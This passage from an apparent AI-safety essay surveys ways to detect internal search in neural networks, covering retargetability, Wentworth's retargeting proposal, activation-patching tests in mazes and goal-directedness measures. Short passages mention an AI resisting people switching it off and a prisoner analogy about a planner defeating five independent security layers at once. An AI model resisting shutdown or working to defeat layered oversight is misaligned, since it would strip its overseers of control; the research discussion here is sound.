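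The choice of distance measure matters here too. If distance is the number of steps remaining, a walker that follows the arrows never moves away from the exit.

To run the test on activations, researchers could displace the state of a looped network and note which activations change most as it recovers. They could then repeat the run while holding those activations fixed, and see whether the state reaches its target by another route. But a network could pass merely because it is redundant. For example, in the face recogniser with three copies of each layer, holding one copy fixed makes no difference.

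A wall added after the arrows were painted would make them fail. But if the system can detect the new wall, it faces a different maze, and the test becomes a stricter one of whether the system can solve unfamiliar problems.

### New targets

Another possible repair in Flint's essay is *retargetability*, which a system has if a microscopic change can give it a different target set while leaving it equally robust. A robot that moves a vase will move it to a different place if someone changes a few numbers in its memory, but no such change will make a ball roll to a different part of a valley. A tree is in between, because growing leaves of another shape would require the same genetic change in every cell. *The ground of optimization* suggests that retargetability may point to something like the concept of an agent.

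*Optimization Concepts in the Game of Life* gives a more formal version. The Game of Life is a grid of live and dead cells, where a fixed rule determines each cell's next state from its neighbours. A pattern of cells is robust for a goal within a set of surroundings C if placing it in any member of C eventually leads to that goal. The pattern is retargetable for a set of goals if, for some single C, a small change can make it robust within C for any goal in the set. Because C is the same for every goal, a pattern can't qualify by becoming much more fragile each time its goal changes. A pattern is more retargetable if it has more possible goals, works in more surroundings and needs smaller changes.

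The halving rule, h ← 0.5h + 0.5c, does as well as possible on all these counts. Any number can be its goal, it converges from any starting value, and changing one constant retargets it. If h has reached 3.5 on its way to 3 and someone changes c to 7, the next values are 5.25, 6.125 and 6.5625, and the remaining distance still halves at each step. A thermostat can also be retargeted, by turning the dial from 18 to 21 degrees, and like the halving rule it maintains its new target without comparing candidates.

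A network that corrects errors can also be retargetable, so by this test a stored bit is a better optimiser than a ball. If someone overwrites three of the five copies in the voting network, the network changes from 11111 to 00000, where it can again recover from up to two wrong copies.

Retargetability separates Flint's ball from the layer that applies the halving rule, even though the two can follow the same trajectory. The layer stores its target in one number, while the ball's target depends on the shape of the whole valley. The test therefore gives useful information about how a system stores its target, but little about how the system reaches it.

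The result also depends on what counts as a small change. Suppose the 25 cells of the maze form a single winding corridor and someone moves the exit from one end to the other. Every arrow then has to be reversed, which is a large change if we count arrows but a small one if we measure the length of the instruction "reverse every arrow". Similarly, a *glider gun* in the Game of Life is a pattern that repeatedly fires small moving patterns in one direction. Rotating the gun alters many cells, but *Optimization Concepts in the Game of Life* counts this as a small change because it is simple to describe.

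Even if only the number of altered entries matters, an engineer can make painted arrows retargetable by storing a set for each of the 25 possible exits and adding a dial to select one. All 25 sets fit into 150 bytes.

Retargetability also conflicts with robustness. *Optimization Concepts in the Game of Life* illustrates this with a general-purpose computer built inside the game. Changing the computer's input gives it a new goal, so it can't be robust to surroundings that change its input. Similarly, a retargetable network can't be robust to changes in the activations that hold its target. Allowing for this improves on the plain convergence criterion, which counts against Leela when an overwritten plan changes its move. But a lasting change after an intervention could now mean either that the network failed to recover or that the researcher retargeted it. To tell which, the researcher would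 have to displace the state again and check whether it returns to the new target.

### Retargeting a network's search

John Wentworth proposed a practical use for retargetability in *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment* (2022). He assumes that a future AI system contains a general-purpose search process and an internal concept of something people would want it to aim for, such as what its user intends. Researchers would find both and rewire the search to aim at the concept. If this worked, they wouldn't have to worry about which objective training had produced, because they would have replaced it.

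Wentworth acknowledges that researchers would still have to choose a good target, and that he wouldn't trust the method with a superintelligence. His proposal also assumes that researchers can already recognise a search process. They couldn't reliably test for one by writing new targets into various parts of a network and checking whether it then pursues them competently, because a network built like a thermostat would also pass.

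The test could also miss networks that do search. In the comments on *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah objects that changing the goal of a search may not be enough, because efficient searches rely on heuristics that may suit only the old goal. His example is *A\**, a route-finding method that at each step extends the partial route with the lowest total of distance covered and estimated distance remaining.

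Suppose A* starts in the middle of a straight corridor with the exit ten cells to the left. If someone moves the exit to ten cells right of the start without changing the estimates, the first cell on the left has a total of 1 + 9 = 10, and the first on the right has a total of 1 + 11 = 12. A* explores all ten cells on the left before it tries the right, so it examines 20 cells instead of ten. The retargeted search would fail in a network with only enough layers to examine ten cells.

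Wentworth replied that a program can often generate its estimates automatically by solving an easier version of the problem. In a maze, ignoring the walls gives the straight-line distance, which works for any start and any exit. Such heuristics depend on the environment but hardly at all on the goal. In the corridor, a program that calculates the estimate from the exit's position would go right immediately.

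This answers the objection well for mazes but less well for chess. Another commenter pointed out that the chess engine Stockfish speeds up its search with heuristics that only help it win. To make it keep as many pawns as possible instead, someone would have to replace those heuristics and recalculate its tables of endgame positions. Stockfish clearly searches, but after a small change it would not pursue the new goal nearly as well as it pursues winning, so it would fail Flint's requirement of equal robustness.

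Shah also asked why training would keep the goal separate from the rest of the search if the network only ever has one goal. Wentworth answered that a search can call itself to solve smaller problems, each with its own goal, so it has to accept different goals even if the overall one never changes. Shah accepted that a trained network might plausibly work like this, though he still expected it to rely mostly on specialised heuristics.

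If Wentworth is right, a researcher could easily retarget the wrong thing. A network planning a long journey might have an overall goal of reaching a city and a temporary goal of reaching the airport. Overwriting the temporary goal would redirect part of the network, which might then pursue its new goal robustly, but the overall goal would stay the same. The square-root routine inside the program that minimises x³/3 − 2x could mislead a researcher in the same way.

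A maze network would be a good place to try the test on activations. Researchers could train a probe to find where the network represents the exit, then overwrite that representation to match a different cell while the input still shows the old exit. If the network receives the maze at every pass, they would have to repeat the change each time, or the input would restore the old exit. They could then check whether the network finds the new exit from many starting cells, and whether it recovers from state perturbations as often as before. A positive result would identify the network's target in that maze, though it might not show whether the network compares routes.

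### New walls and new goals

The reviewer who called Flint's clause about perturbations redundant objected more seriously that the definition leaves out an essential property of AI. The reviewer thinks an agent can steer a whole class of universes towards an outcome without knowing in advance which one it is in. If we ignore this, the reviewer argues, a theory of dangerous optimisation must also cover pandemics, because bacteria optimise for infection.

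The reviewer was defining agency, not search, but the idea suggests a stronger test, in which researchers could change a maze's walls and exit together and see whether the system still gets out. This differs from retargeting because the new goal is part of the input, so a single, unaltered system has to solve every problem. Flint observed in a reply to another commenter that writing new coordinates into a robot's memory amounts to using a different robot for each task.

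The test is much harder to pass with painted arrows. A grid of five by five cells has 40 places for an internal wall, four in each row and four in each column. Each place can be walled or open, so there are 2⁴⁰, or about 10¹², layouts. Of these, 557,568,000 have exactly one route between any two cells. At 150 bytes per layout for all 25 exits, storing arrows for these mazes alone would take about 84 gigabytes. A network with a million four-byte weights holds 4 megabytes. If it can solve all these mazes, it must be working out at least some of its moves from the walls when it runs.

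This *storage argument* needs care in practice because nobody can test every layout. If researchers trained a network on ten million random layouts, a new random layout would have about a 1 in 100,000 chance of being among them, so exact memorisation is easy to rule out. But many random mazes have short routes, and a network might do well on them by treating each new maze like a similar one it had stored. Researchers should therefore concentrate on mazes where the route is long and moving one wall changes most of it.

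Even then, a network could work out its answer without searching. A single rule that works in every maze would need fewer resources than either search or a table, but Hubinger and colleagues' toy model leaves out this possibility.

NicholasKees and janus describe search as a compressed version of a larger policy. A short program that looks ahead could in principle produce the same moves as a long book of chess openings. In *What's General-Purpose Search* (2022), the sequel to his proposal, johnswentworth argues that training favours compact solutions, so varied problems should lead to general-purpose search. But this reasoning applies to any short program that solves the problems, and in some cases that program is a heuristic. NicholasKees and janus also note that an ordinary transformer can't reuse a subroutine from one layer in another, so it has to learn a separate copy for each. A search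 that needs the same evaluation many times is therefore much less compact in such a network than in a program that can reuse code.

### Rules that solve every maze

A walker in an unfamiliar maze can keep its right hand on the wall. At each cell, it takes the first open direction in the order right, straight on, left, back. If the maze has only one route between any two cells, this rule takes the walker through every cell, using each passage at most once in each direction. In any of the 557,568,000 mazes, the walker therefore reaches any exit from any start in at most 48 steps. It only has to remember which way it is facing, which takes two bits, and recognise the exit when it gets there.

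This heuristic also meets the reviewer's demand as I have stated it, because the walker succeeds across a class of mazes without knowing which one it is in. The reviewer could reply that an agent must also learn. A learner entering the same maze again would go straight to the exit, while the walker would repeat its detours. But an engineer could have the walker record its path and, whenever it returned to a cell, erase the steps it had taken since it was last there. In a maze with a single route, the remaining record is the direct route from start to exit. The walker would then learn the route without comparing it with any other.

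Researchers could make the test stricter by allowing several routes and requiring the shortest. A walker with its hand on the wall might then go round in circles or arrive late, and dead-end filling would fail because it leaves every route open. Another general method would still pass, although it never calculates the length of a route. It marks the exit, and at each step it marks every unmarked cell that has an open passage to a marked one, painting an arrow towards that neighbour. If there are several such neighbours, it chooses between them using a fixed order of directions. Because the marks first reach each cell by a shortest route, the arrows lead from every cell to the exit along a shortest route.

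Computer scientists call this method *breadth-first search*. It is doubtful whether it meets the definition in *Risks from Learned Optimization*, because it represents the exit but doesn't score any route. The corridor rule from the discussion of looped networks does compare lengths. If both methods break ties the same way, they produce the same arrows in every layout where all the cells connect, so a researcher who tested a network on all of these layouts, with every exit, couldn't tell from its answers which method it used.

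As the problems become more varied and the standard of success rises, simple rules stop working, and the methods that still work look more like search. The varied-problem test is therefore more useful than a test of recovery from a displaced state. A network that passes it at least computes its answers from the particular problem, unlike a ball, a random network or a table of arrows. But variety alone can't show that a network is searching. OpenAI Five encountered far more situations in Dota 2 than it could have stored separately, and Hubinger still guessed that it consisted largely of heuristics.

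The test can also exclude a system that searches in only one kind of environment. Stockfish can handle many different chess positions, but it can't solve a maze. Researchers therefore have to choose a class of problems that suits the network, and if they choose the problems it was trained on, they may learn only that training succeeded.

To apply this behavioural test to activations, researchers could run a feedforward network on two mazes, A and B, and copy only the activations that represent the exit from B's run into A's, since copying the whole state would only turn A's run into B's. The mixed state combines A's walls with B's exit, and the right answer may be a route that neither run contained. If the network produces that route, its later layers must have worked it out after the change. Repeating the experiment at different layers would show roughly where the network works out the route.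 For example, if the copied exit leads to a correct new route at layer 5 but has no effect at layer 10, the network has probably either settled on a route between those layers or moved the exit information elsewhere.

A success would be good evidence that the network plans its route from the walls and the exit, though it could do so by comparing routes or by spreading marks from the exit until they reach the start. A failure would be harder to interpret. NicholasKees and janus warn that a network's representations depend on one another, and ask whether anyone could make a network believe that 2 + 2 = 5 without destroying its ability to do arithmetic. Similarly, a network might represent an exit partly by its relation to the nearby walls, so copying that representation into another maze could produce a state that makes no sense.

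## Repairs that look at the mechanism, and the view that no sharp line exists

Breadth-first search and the corridor rule can produce the same route out of every maze, although only the corridor rule compares lengths. To tell such methods apart, researchers have to look at how a network arrives at its answer.

### Candidates, scores and selection

One commenter on Flint's essay would define optimisation by the computation a system carries out rather than by its outcomes. The commenter points out that flicking a switch can turn a powerful AI system into one that optimises nothing. To explain why such a small disturbance should count as a large one, we already need to know which part of the system does the optimising. The commenter first proposes that an agent optimises if it plans towards a goal using abstractions. This excludes evolution, so the commenter expects to have to broaden the definition,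 but still prefers a roughly correct definition to a precise one that is wrong.

Hubinger and colleagues' 2019 search definition suggests a more exact version for activations. The network must represent several candidates, score each by the same standard, and choose by the score. If it does, raising one candidate's score inside the network should make the network choose that candidate.

Suppose again that four plans score 3, 9, 4 and 7, so the network picks the second. If researchers raise the third plan's score, the network's choice should not change until that score passes 9. They can then lower the second plan's score to 8 and try again. If the network compares the plans, the third plan should now win as soon as its score passes 8. If a separate rule accepts the third plan whenever its signal is strong enough, lowering the second plan's score should not change how strong that signal must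 be.

A walker that only looks up distances can still pass this test. Instead of an arrow, someone could paint numbers on the floor of each cell, giving the distance to the exit in each open direction. The walker takes the direction with the lowest number, and repainting a 7 as a 1 changes its choice. It selects among candidates by score, but whoever painted the numbers worked out the scores in advance. To exclude this walker, researchers also have to change the maze. If they open a wall near the exit, the corridor rule will calculate new numbers, but the painted ones will stay the same.

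The last layer of a language model is harder to exclude. Like the last layer of an image classifier, it scores every possible output, so raising the score of "Rome" far enough above that of "Paris" changes the most likely answer, whatever the earlier layers do. These scores also change with the prompt. But this layer, too, lacks a single objective that researchers could replace to rank all the tokens by another standard. In a route planner, by contrast, changing one setting from distance to cost could reorder all the routes. A strict version of the test would therefore require researchers to find the objective as well as the candidates and their scores.

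Once researchers have found all of these, convergence is not further evidence of search. The program that reads 3, 9, 4 and 7 once and the version that keeps cycling through the list both select by a score, though only the cycling version recovers when someone overwrites its memory. Convergence can also make search harder to detect, because layers that correct errors may remove a small change researchers make to a score before it affects the choice. Measurements of activation plateaus could still help researchers decide how large a change to make.

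### Searching over something other than solutions

The candidate-score test assumes that researchers can recognise a candidate. NicholasKees and janus doubt this. They argue that a search can get many of its bits of optimisation by simplifying the problem before it compares any answers.

NicholasKees and janus give the example of chess masters, who memorise positions from real games better than novices do because they treat familiar groups of pieces as single units. The advantage disappears when the pieces are placed at random, which suggests that the masters' concepts leave out most possible arrangements. A network that searched in similarly compressed terms would have fewer candidates to consider, but a researcher might be unable to interpret its code for each one. NicholasKees and janus expect stronger compression to make the code harder to find, because it removes the patterns that distinguish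 a representation from noise.

A search can also compare things that aren't solutions. Suppose a network has to find an hour for a meeting of six people, in a week of five days with eight working hours each. It could score all 40 hours. Or it could compare the six people, find the one with the fewest free hours, and consider only that person's free hours. If there are four of them, the network has removed 3.3 of the 5.3 bits of uncertainty without scoring any hours. A researcher looking for 40 scores would not find them. If they found the six people's scores instead and changed one, they might see the network switch to another person's free hours, and wrongly conclude that its objective was to find busy people.

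NicholasKees and janus also warn that a failed probe experiment does not prove that a network proposes no candidates, because it tests only whether the network represents them in a form the probe can read. A successful probe can also mislead, since one that seems to detect how safe the king is may really be detecting the number of pieces on the board. Until researchers know which questions to ask, NicholasKees and janus would put more effort into methods that record a great deal about a network at once.

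These difficulties affect negative results most. If researchers find candidates, scores and an objective, and changing each has the predicted effect, they have good evidence of search. Failing to find them is weaker evidence against search, because the network may represent them in a way the researchers didn't think to look for.

### Explaining behaviour by goals or by mechanisms

Another repair does not require finding the candidates. The philosopher Daniel Dennett holds that we are justified in treating a system as having beliefs and goals when that helps us predict its behaviour. *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) turns this idea into a calculation. It describes a *device* by a rule that gives its output for each input, and an *agent* by a goal that it pursues more or less competently.

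Let M_d be the probability of the observed behaviour averaged over all the devices under consideration, giving more weight to those that seemed more plausible beforehand. Let M_g be the same average for agents. If a system is equally likely beforehand to be a device or an agent, Bayes' rule gives

P(agent | behaviour) = M_g / (M_g + M_d).

Orseau and colleagues tried this on a triangle moving around a grid with walls and four balloons. Under the device explanation, the triangle chose each move from its last move and whatever was directly in front of it. Under the agent explanation, it headed for one of the balloons and usually made the best available move. When the triangle went straight to a balloon, the agent explanation made its moves about 940 times as probable as the device explanation did. The agent explanation also fit better when the triangle took 66 steps to reach a balloon 36 steps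 away. When the triangle followed the walls, like the walker with its hand on the wall, the device explanation fit much better.

The method also handles the ball in a bowl well. Orseau and colleagues discuss a similar case, a falling stone. Newton's laws predict the whole path of a thrown stone, whereas saying that the stone wants to reach the ground doesn't explain why the path is a parabola. A thermostat is a borderline case because "start heating if it is too cold" and "keep the room near the chosen temperature" are about equally simple.

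But a system can look like an agent without planning anything. Suppose a staircase-shaped corridor leads up to a balloon, and the triangle has made 12 moves along it, going straight where it can and turning where it meets a wall. It has faced four kinds of situation, three times each, and has made the same move every time it faced the same kind.

In the formulas that Orseau and colleagues use, the device explanation has to estimate these habits from the moves themselves. In each kind of situation, it assigns the move that occurs a probability of 1/4 the first time, 2/5 the second and 3/6 the third. These multiply to 0.05, so M_d is 0.05⁴, or about six in a million. The agent explanation computes the best move for each goal and only has to estimate how reliably the triangle makes it. It assigns the moves probabilities of 1/2, 2/3, 3/4 and so on up to 12/13, which multiply to 1/13. If only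 one of the four goals fits, M_g is about 1/52. The agent explanation therefore makes the moves about 3,000 times as probable, although a triangle with only four fixed habits would have made the same moves.

Orseau and colleagues accept that a purely reactive system can count as an agent. They mention the policy network of AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go. This network plays well even without tree search, and "it wants to win" is a far shorter description of it than a list of its weights. Having such a short description may be a good reason to call the network an agent, but it doesn't show that the network compares candidates.

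MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, measure how much better a goal predicts behaviour than random guessing does. Suppose a system in situation s chooses one of n options, and U is a utility function, which gives each outcome a value. They first work out how a system pursuing U would behave at each level of competence β:

π_β(d | s) = exp(β · E[U | d, s]) / Σ exp(β · E[U | d′, s]),

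where E[U | d, s] is the expected utility of choosing d, and the sum runs over all the options d′. If β is 0, the system chooses at random. As β grows, the system chooses the best option more and more often. The *maximum entropy goal-directedness*, or MEG, of the system's actual policy π is

MEG_U(π) = max over β of E_π[log π_β(d | s) − log(1/n)].

For several decisions, they add up this quantity before choosing the best β.

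Their example is a mouse with cheese either to its left or to its right. U is +1 if it gets the cheese and −1 if it doesn't. If the mouse goes towards the cheese 80 per cent of the time, the best β is log 2, which gives exactly that rate. The average log probability of the mouse's choices is 0.8 log 0.8 + 0.2 log 0.2 = −0.50, compared with log ½ = −0.69 for guessing, so MEG is 0.19. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, the highest possible with two options. A mouse that always runs away from it gets the same score, because β can be negative and its behaviour is just as predictable from the cheese's position.

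If researchers don't know the goal, they can look for the utility function that gives the highest score. MacDermott and colleagues tested this on a small grid by widening the goal area from one square to four. The score for reaching the goal area fell, because more policies could now succeed by accident. The highest score over all the utility functions they considered stayed high, because the best policy still went to the nearest goal squares and so looked strongly directed at them.

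### Applying these measures to activations

Both measures were designed for behaviour, though MacDermott and colleagues hope to extend theirs with utility functions that depend on a network's hidden states. A more direct approach would treat the activations at one layer as a decision and those at a later layer as its outcome. MEG requires researchers to test other policies in the same environment, which is hard with most real systems but easy here because they can overwrite activations. They would still have to limit the calculation to a few variables, since MacDermott and colleagues expect it to require a great deal of computation with many.

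The choice of those variables can determine the result. MacDermott and colleagues point out that every deterministic policy is maximally goal-directed towards its own actions if the utility functions are flexible enough. A layer normally gives the same output for the same input, so even a random network could get the highest score for producing exactly the activations it produces. A more sensible target would avoid this, but MEG would still depend only on how the decision varies with its inputs and what effects it has. It would therefore give the same score to the layer that applies the halving rule and to the program that reaches the same values by scoring thousands of candidates.

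The calculation in *Agents and Devices* has a different problem, because a network's weights already give a complete device description. At 16 bits per weight, this description is about 128 billion bits long for Llama 3.1 8B. If researchers penalise the description for its length, a short goal that predicts the activations fairly well may be the better explanation, at least until encoding its errors takes more bits than the weights would. If they treat the weights as known, the device explanation predicts every activation, and no goal can predict them better. Orseau and colleagues intend their probability to depend on the observer's knowledge, but whether a network searches shouldn't depend on whether the observer knows its weights.

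Researchers could still use explanation-based measures to decide which goal to look for. In Hubinger's mazes, "reach the exit" and "reach the arrow" predict a network's moves equally well until someone moves the arrow away from the exit. MacDermott and colleagues suggest interventions like this might distinguish real goals from ones that only fit the usual situations. They also think reverse-engineering a network's algorithm could have advantages over their own method, though in 2024 they judged behavioural methods more practical.

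### Whether there is a boundary to detect

These repairs try to separate networks that search from networks that don't. Another group of researchers, responding to NicholasKees and janus, argue that there may be no such boundary. They compare a network to a chess grandmaster who has one second to choose a move. The grandmaster has little time for tree search and relies on heuristics, many of them developed through years of careful search. With more time, the grandmaster might calculate a few moves ahead, skip the obviously bad ones, and recognise a position from which the next five moves are familiar.

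On this view, a network is likely to combine fragments of several search methods with many heuristics, and its ability to plan will grow gradually. No single sign would show that it had begun to search. The researchers also think the search definition, taken literally, could apply to the attention layers of any transformer, since these scan many positions and give some more weight than others. They would rather find out whether a network can make long-term plans that could cause serious harm.

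They make some testable predictions. A language model that plays both chess and Go should use different internal components for each, although one tree-search program could play both. Networks trained on the *knapsack problem*, choosing the most valuable set of items within a weight limit, should not rediscover the standard algorithms. One commenter disagrees about small knapsack problems. A standard method works out the best total value for each weight limit in turn, and the commenter expects a network with more layers than the largest weight to learn it. The researchers reply that such a result would change their view.

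In his comments on Flint's essay, Rohin Shah also sees an advantage in making search and internal objectives less central, as Flint's definition does. He suggests calling a program an optimising AI if adding it to some interesting environment turns the whole into an optimising system. The more tasks it can do this for, and the more varied they are, the more general its intelligence. As such programs become more general, he argues, they also withstand more disturbances, which might include people trying to switch them off. This argument for taking the risk seriously doesn't depend on finding an objective inside the program.

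Shah acknowledges that Flint's terms make it hard to say what it means for an AI to be trying to do what its user wants. Flint suggests that an AI is aligned with a person if adding it leaves the target set of the person's activities unchanged and affects only how quickly or robustly they reach that set. This standard is reasonable, but people can apply it only by observing where the combined system ends up. If researchers stopped looking for objectives inside the network, they would lose the chance of an earlier warning.

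The loss is smaller if many dangerous networks have no explicit objective to read. A commenter in a related discussion worries about the same kind of failure as in Hubinger's mazes, but defines a system's goal as whatever best explains its behaviour. A method for finding explicit objectives would miss some systems that fail this way, so a negative result could give false reassurance.

### Why a gradual difference can still matter

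Even if search and heuristics form a continuum, a thermostat is close to the heuristic end, and a program that lists plans and scores each of them is close to the search end. One defender of the search definition thinks it is enough to point to clear examples of optimising algorithms and say "stuff like that". Researchers can use a distinction without a sharp boundary, much as doctors can treat high blood pressure without agreeing on the exact reading at which it begins.

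One commenter thinks that even a small amount of search matters, and compares three prisoners to show why. Alice thinks about nothing but escape. Carol makes no plans but would walk out if she found a door open. Bob lives like Carol for 23 hours a day and works on escape plans for one, yet a prison architect should treat him like Alice. Suppose the prison has five layers of security, each of which fails 10 per cent of the time. If the failures are independent, all five will fail together only once in 100,000 times. Carol will therefore almost certainly stay inside, whereas Bob can plan to make all five fail at once.

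The comparison shows why the share of a network's computation that consists of search may be a poor measure of danger. Infrequent search is also harder to detect. A researcher who examined Bob at a random hour would usually find nothing, and a perturbation experiment averaged over ordinary text could miss search that a network uses for only a few tokens.

### Whether training favours search

How often researchers should expect to find search depends partly on what training rewards. The usual argument for expecting it is that a short search program with a simple objective can replace a long list of rules. *Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search* objects that this argument is much weaker when, as in most modern networks, the amount of computation is fixed and training doesn't strongly favour short descriptions. A network that searches uses computation and memory that it could have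 used to run better heuristics.

In a chess position with 30 legal moves, a network that evaluates each move separately can spend only a thirtieth of its computation on each. It may do better by using all its computation to recognise the kind of position it is in. Hubinger and colleagues' toy model leaves this out because it accounts for what it takes to learn to search, but not for the computation needed to run the search. The argument applies only to inner search, and its author allows that training might produce other kinds of inner optimisation.

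One commenter replies that training may favour simple behaviour indirectly. If more settings of the weights produce simple behaviour than complicated behaviour, training from random weights is more likely to end up with something simple. This would weaken the objection, but it would support search only if a search with a simple objective is simpler for a network to represent than a collection of heuristics. Another participant knows of no explicit evidence for this and would like to see experiments on it.

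Part of the disagreement is about the word "search". A commenter argues that good search methods find good solutions to many kinds of problem, using estimates, subproblems and analogies to save work instead of listing every action and evaluating its consequences. The post's author replies that people who solve problems this way may evaluate only a few dozen possibilities, which is not very search-like. The author also finds it strange to apply the word to Gauss-Jordan elimination, which solves simultaneous equations directly, without considering alternatives. If "search" has the commenter's broader meaning, a network could search with little enough computation for training to favour it, but the candidate-score test might find few candidates or none.

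The argument about resources is weaker for looped networks, which can reuse the same weights and run for longer on harder problems. A language model that writes out its reasoning can also use many forward passes for one answer, and store candidates and their evaluations in the text. Researchers who looked only at activations within a single pass could find only heuristics even though the model as a whole was comparing plans.
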